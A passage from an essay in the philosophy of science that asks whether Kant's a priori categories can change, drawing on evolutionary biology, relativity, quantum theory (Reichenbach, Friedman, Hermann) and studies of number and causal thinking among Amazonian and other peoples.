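Real changes would usually be slower. A new mutation begins in one person, and in a population of a million it would take roughly another 930 generations to reach 1 per cent. About 98 per cent of mutations with so small an advantage die out by chance while still rare. A form of thought presumably also depends on many genes, and sexual reproduction keeps breaking up combinations that work well together.

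Even so, time is not the main obstacle. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and Lorenz thought that aspects of the world which now escape us might come within reach of experience in what a geologist would call the near future. It is harder to meet the two conditions. Nearly everyone has two legs, for example. Genes build them, but most people with only one leg have lost the other through injury or illness, and their children have two. Breeders use the equation

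*R = h² × S*

where *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the population's average, *h²* is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation. If *h²* is close to zero, even very strong selection has almost no effect. The expectation that objects persist may be like having two legs, in that genes are responsible for it but not for any differences between healthy people.

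Selection can itself keep a trait in this state. A child who didn't expect a parent to go on existing behind a tree would struggle constantly, so any mutation that removed this expectation would soon disappear. Other abilities, such as searching, hiding and planning, also depend on it. Riedl called this dependence "burden", and argued that the more later structures rely on a trait, the harder it is for evolution to alter it. Lorenz made a similar point about rigid structures in general. A horse can do more than an amoeba because it has a skeleton, but the skeleton also limits how it can move.

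Human genes have changed in recent millennia. Variants that let adults digest milk spread after people began to keep cattle, and Tibetans have variants that help them live at high altitude. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed the DNA of more than 8,000 ancient people from western Eurasia and reported that selection had favoured hundreds of variants. Some of these are associated today with higher scores on intelligence tests and more years of schooling.

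That finding isn't yet evidence about Kant's categories. The scores measure how well people solve problems, and everyone who takes the tests already thinks in terms of objects and causes. A variant linked with schooling today could also have spread for a different reason among farmers who had no schools. To show that a category was evolving, researchers would have to find people who inherited a different way of representing causes or objects, and show that it affected how many children they had.

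### Physics without Euclid

Scientific change is much easier to document. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent alternatives to Euclid's geometry, which Kant had considered a priori. The surface of a globe illustrates the difference. A walk from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the pole traces a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees instead of 180.

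The difference almost vanishes in a small triangle. On a sphere of radius *R*, the angles of a triangle with area *A* add up to *A/R²* radians more than 180 degrees. For a triangular field of one square kilometre on Earth, the excess is about 1.4 millionths of a degree, so a surveyor can treat the field as flat.

In *Kant, Kuhn, and the Rationality of Science*, Friedman (2002) describes how Helmholtz tried to save part of Kant's view. Helmholtz thought that only experience could show whether space was Euclidean, but that its curvature must be the same everywhere, because otherwise nobody could move a rigid measuring rod without deforming it. Einstein's 1915 general theory of relativity abandoned this requirement too. In his theory, matter and energy curve space and time by different amounts in different places, and planets and light follow the straightest paths available. He predicted that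 starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.7 seconds of arc, and astronomers confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919.

A defender might answer that Kant was describing how space appears to us, and that physicists are free to use another geometry. Reichenbach considered a similar defence of Kant's view of time and rejected it as foreign to Kant, who believed that the forms of intuition were presuppositions of science as well as features of our sensations. The defence keeps Euclidean space as an inborn form, but only by giving up the claim that it is constitutive of physics.

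### What Reichenbach kept of Kant

Reichenbach argued that Kant used "a priori" in two senses, "true for all time" and "constituting the concept of the object". He thought relativity refuted the first but not the second.

Physicists describe the world with equations, but perception alone does not tell them what the symbols stand for. They also need principles, such as those that say when something observed at two different times is the same particle, or how lengths combine. Reichenbach called these "principles of coordination" and distinguished them from particular laws, which connect one physical quantity with another. Principles of coordination are constitutive because, without them, physicists would have no definite objects for their laws to describe. They are satisfactory if different ways of measuring a quantity lead to the same value. This condition is not met if, for example, a theory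 implies that starlight bends by 1.7 seconds of arc but the telescope shows 10.

Kant thought no observation could count against constitutive principles, because people have to rely on them to observe anything. Reichenbach replied that physicists can often keep a single principle whatever the evidence, but that they need a whole system of principles, and evidence can contradict the system even if each principle could be kept on its own.

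His example was absolute time, the idea that whether two distant events happen at the same moment does not depend on who observes them. He argued that this would make sense only if there were no upper limit to the speed of physical processes. Measurements on electrons suggest that there is one. An electron's kinetic energy is 1.3 times the energy equivalent of its mass at 90 per cent of the speed of light, 6.1 times at 99 per cent and 21.4 times at 99.9 per cent. To keep absolute time, we would have to suppose that this curve suddenly bends just beyond the last measurement, and no physicist would extend any other set of data like that. We therefore have to give up either absolute time or the ordinary method of drawing conclusions from measurements.

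New principles may have to be tested with instruments whose design assumes the old ones. Reichenbach argued that this can work because the old principles can be approximately true. When the physicist Loránd Eötvös used a sensitive balance to confirm that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, he assumed that Euclid's geometry held inside the apparatus. His result later supported a theory in which that geometry fails on the scale of the stars. The theory doesn't undermine his measurement, because the two geometries agree almost perfectly over the length of the balance.

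### Friedman against Quine

Quine drew a more radical conclusion from the same history. In 1951 he compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. A conflict with experience can lead us to revise any belief, including those of mathematics and logic. Beliefs near the centre differ from the rest only in how readily we revise them, so no beliefs are a priori in any special sense.

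Friedman thinks this misses how theories are built. Newton introduced the calculus, three laws of motion and the law of gravitation to solve a single problem. But without the calculus he could not have stated that force equals mass times acceleration, since acceleration is a rate of change at an instant. The law of gravitation says that all bodies accelerate towards one another, which means nothing until we know what the accelerations are relative to. The laws of motion settle this by picking out the frames of reference in which they hold.

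General relativity has the same structure. Einstein needed Bernhard Riemann's mathematics of variable curvature to formulate the theory. He also needed a principle linking the straightest paths in that mathematics to the paths of falling bodies. Friedman argues that without this link, Einstein's equations for gravity would be neither true nor false, because they would not be about anything we can observe.

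Friedman calls these principles constitutive but relative to a theory, an idea he traces to Reichenbach. They make a theory possible, and later physicists can replace them along with it. They were not simply the beliefs that scientists were most reluctant to give up, since the calculus was so controversial that Newton disguised his use of it.

This is a good description of physics, but it departs far from Kant. Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Relativizing the A Priori By Way of Reflective Judgement*, quotes Einstein's remark that Kant's a priori elements were supposed never to conflict with any reasonable future theory, and that anyone who thinks this unattainable should probably not call themselves a Kantian. She adds that if these principles determine what scientists can conceive, scientists seem to have no way to conceive of replacing them. Friedman points out that the new theory contains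 the old one as an approximation. If we let the speed of light in Einstein's equations grow without limit, we get Newton's. But as he admits, physicists can see this only once they have the new theory, so it doesn't explain what could make it reasonable to start looking for one.

### Atoms that decay without warning

Kant treated Euclidean space as a form of intuition, but cause is one of his categories, and quantum theory affects it directly. Two atoms of the same radioactive element in the same state may decay a thousand years apart. Physicists can calculate the probability of decay for any period, but in the standard theory nothing about either atom determines when it will decay. Werner Heisenberg, one of the theory's founders, concluded in *Physics and Philosophy* (1958) that the law of causality no longer applies in quantum theory. He added that the conservation of matter, which Kant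 had also tried to establish a priori, fails for elementary particles.

The philosopher Grete Hermann, who belonged to a Kantian school, went to Leipzig in the 1930s to discuss this with Heisenberg. In *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in the Philosophy of Nature*, she argues that quantum theory limits what we can predict but not what has a cause. In her view, the only good reason to stop looking for an event's causes is that we already know them. She thought quantum theory supplies those causes, but only after the event.

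Hermann used a thought experiment in which a single particle of light bounces off an electron, enters a microscope and marks a photographic plate. If the plate is where the lenses form an image, the mark shows where the electron was. If the plate is where parallel rays meet, the mark shows which direction the light came from, and therefore how much momentum the electron gained. The same thing happened to the electron in both cases, but the physicist has to describe it differently. Hermann concluded that a quantum description is always relative to an observation. After seeing the mark, the physicist can work back to what must have produced it.

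Hermann was right that an unpredictable event could still have a cause. But her causes are part of a description that depends on the result, so they do not give us the earlier difference that Kant's principle requires between an atom that decayed and one that did not. *Hermann and the Relative Context of Observation* (2016) offers a reading in which she was less concerned with rescuing causality than with this relativity, and Kant's categories no longer apply literally.

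Physicists can keep strict causality in another way. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory that makes the same predictions as standard quantum theory, but the exact positions of particles determine everything that happens. In this theory, particles far apart must influence each other instantly. This violates the principle that influences travel from place to place, which Reichenbach had listed among those that had seemed a priori. So physicists can keep the causal principle only if they give up another principle of the same kind, as they gave up absolute time.

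Quantum theory therefore does not prove that some events have no cause, but physicists have worked successfully for a century without assuming that every event has one. This is strong evidence for Boltzmann's suggestion that knowledge requires many regularities but could be possible despite exceptions.

### Is some framework always necessary?

Kantians can reply that physics has refuted only particular principles. In *A Fourfold Classification of Scientific Principles*, Fasol separates assumptions that belong to one theory, such as the claim that space is Euclidean, from assumptions that any science needs, such as the claim that nature follows laws that mathematics can express. Scientists may change how they apply the second kind. Physicists once took lawfulness to mean continuous causal laws, and after quantum theory they also accepted statistical ones. But Fasol argues that people who stopped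 looking for regularities altogether would have given up science rather than found a new theory.

Reichenbach had anticipated this reply in 1920. Kant held that the quantity of substance is constant, but physicists found that mass changes with speed. A Kantian could easily respond that mass had not been the real substance and that something else must be constant. If that failed too, the Kantian could claim only that *some* number stays the same in every event. Reichenbach thought the principle would then be empty, and that it might still turn out to be false.

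He applied the same reasoning to the assumption that careful measurements of one quantity must agree. Suppose every constant of nature has the form *C + ka*, where *a* is tiny and *k* is a small whole number that varies for no reason. Nobody would notice the variation in large quantities. With very small ones, two identical processes at the same place and time would give different values, but physicists could still find laws for the averages.

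Fasol could fairly say that this imaginary world is still lawful. It is hard to see how anyone could know anything in a world without even statistical regularities, and Boltzmann had said much the same about bodies that moved at random. But the principle that there are some regularities is too weak to imply that every event has a cause, and a Kantian who defends only this principle no longer disagrees with Boltzmann about causality.

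### Intuition did not follow

Physicists changed their principles within a few decades, but human intuition seems not to have changed. In a study published in 2011, Véronique Izard and colleagues asked villagers from the Munduruku, an Indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, many of whom have had little schooling, about straight lines and triangles on a perfectly flat surface. Their answers mostly agreed with Euclid, and when they estimated the missing angle of a triangle, the three angles added up to about 180 degrees. Young American children who had not studied geometry did less well, so this intuition may develop during childhood.

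Learning the science doesn't remove such intuitions. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked educated adults to judge statements as quickly as they could. People took longer and made more mistakes when the scientific answer conflicted with the naive one. For example, they found it harder to confirm that the Earth goes round the Sun than that the Moon goes round the Earth. Some naive beliefs are learned, but if even these persist, we should not expect inborn ones to disappear.

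This supports Boltzmann's claim that inherited laws of thought are fallible, and it fits his explanation of where they came from. An ancestor who treated the ground as Euclidean made errors no larger than the surveyor's, which were too small for selection to correct. But it counts against his hope that we can change the laws of thought, if he meant the inborn ones. Einstein needed Riemann's mathematics and a willingness to trust it over what he could picture, but he didn't need a new intuition of space.

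The view that our inherited forms fix the limits of human thought faces a bigger problem, because people have understood and tested theories that do not fit those forms. Lorenz recognized this. He regarded the inborn forms as tools that the mind uses, and thought people could outgrow them. This change happens through science, although Lorenz came to the idea through biology.

### Counting without number words

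Evidence for cultural change comes from societies with few number words. The Munduruku have words for numbers up to about five, and they also use the word for five loosely for larger groups. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues reported tests of 55 Munduruku speakers and a smaller group of French speakers. The Munduruku did nearly as well as the French at judging which of two clouds of up to 80 dots had more dots. In another task, people watched some dots go into a can on a screen and some come out, then had to say how many were left, which was never more than two. The Munduruku did well if only a few dots had gone in, but they became much less accurate as that number rose, while the French were nearly always right.

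The Pirahã, another Amazonian people, have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that when he laid out objects and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of batteries, they were accurate up to two or three. Beyond that they made more and more mistakes, though their answers still rose with the number he showed. Gordon thought the language had words for "one", "two" and "many". Michael Frank and colleagues later asked speakers to describe a group of ten objects as the researchers took objects away, and some used the supposed word for "one" when there were still six.

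Frank and colleagues also repeated the matching tests in 2008, using spools of thread and balloons. When people could see the spools and place a balloon beside each one, they made almost no mistakes, even with ten. They made many more when the spools were hidden first, or when they had to build their row at right angles to the original. The researchers concluded that the Pirahã understand exact matching between two groups, and that number words are a technology for remembering exact numbers of objects that are out of sight.

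Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed part of this in 2012. In a different village, they found that people made mistakes with quantities above three even in the simplest matching task. Madora had earlier taught some number words in the village where Frank's team worked, which might explain the better results there. That would strengthen the case for number words as a technology, but make it less clear that people understand exact matching without them.

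The results might reflect a lack of practice rather than a lack of words, since neither people had much use for exact numbers. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language but lived among people who counted and used money. The deaf adults held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but were often slightly wrong when there were more than three. People apparently don't learn to count just by living in a society that does.

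These studies show that much of what we consider basic arithmetic is a recent cultural achievement, but not that some people lack one of Kant's categories. His categories of quantity were unity, plurality and totality, and someone who puts one balloon beside each spool seems to have some grasp of all three. Because children can learn to count within a few years, the difference between these societies and others is not evidence of a genetic difference.

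Cultures also differ in what people think needs a cause. In the 1920s the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa, whose raised granaries sometimes collapsed on people resting in the shade beneath them. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports, but they also wanted to know why the granary fell when those particular people were sitting there. They attributed this to witchcraft, whereas a European would probably have called it a coincidence.
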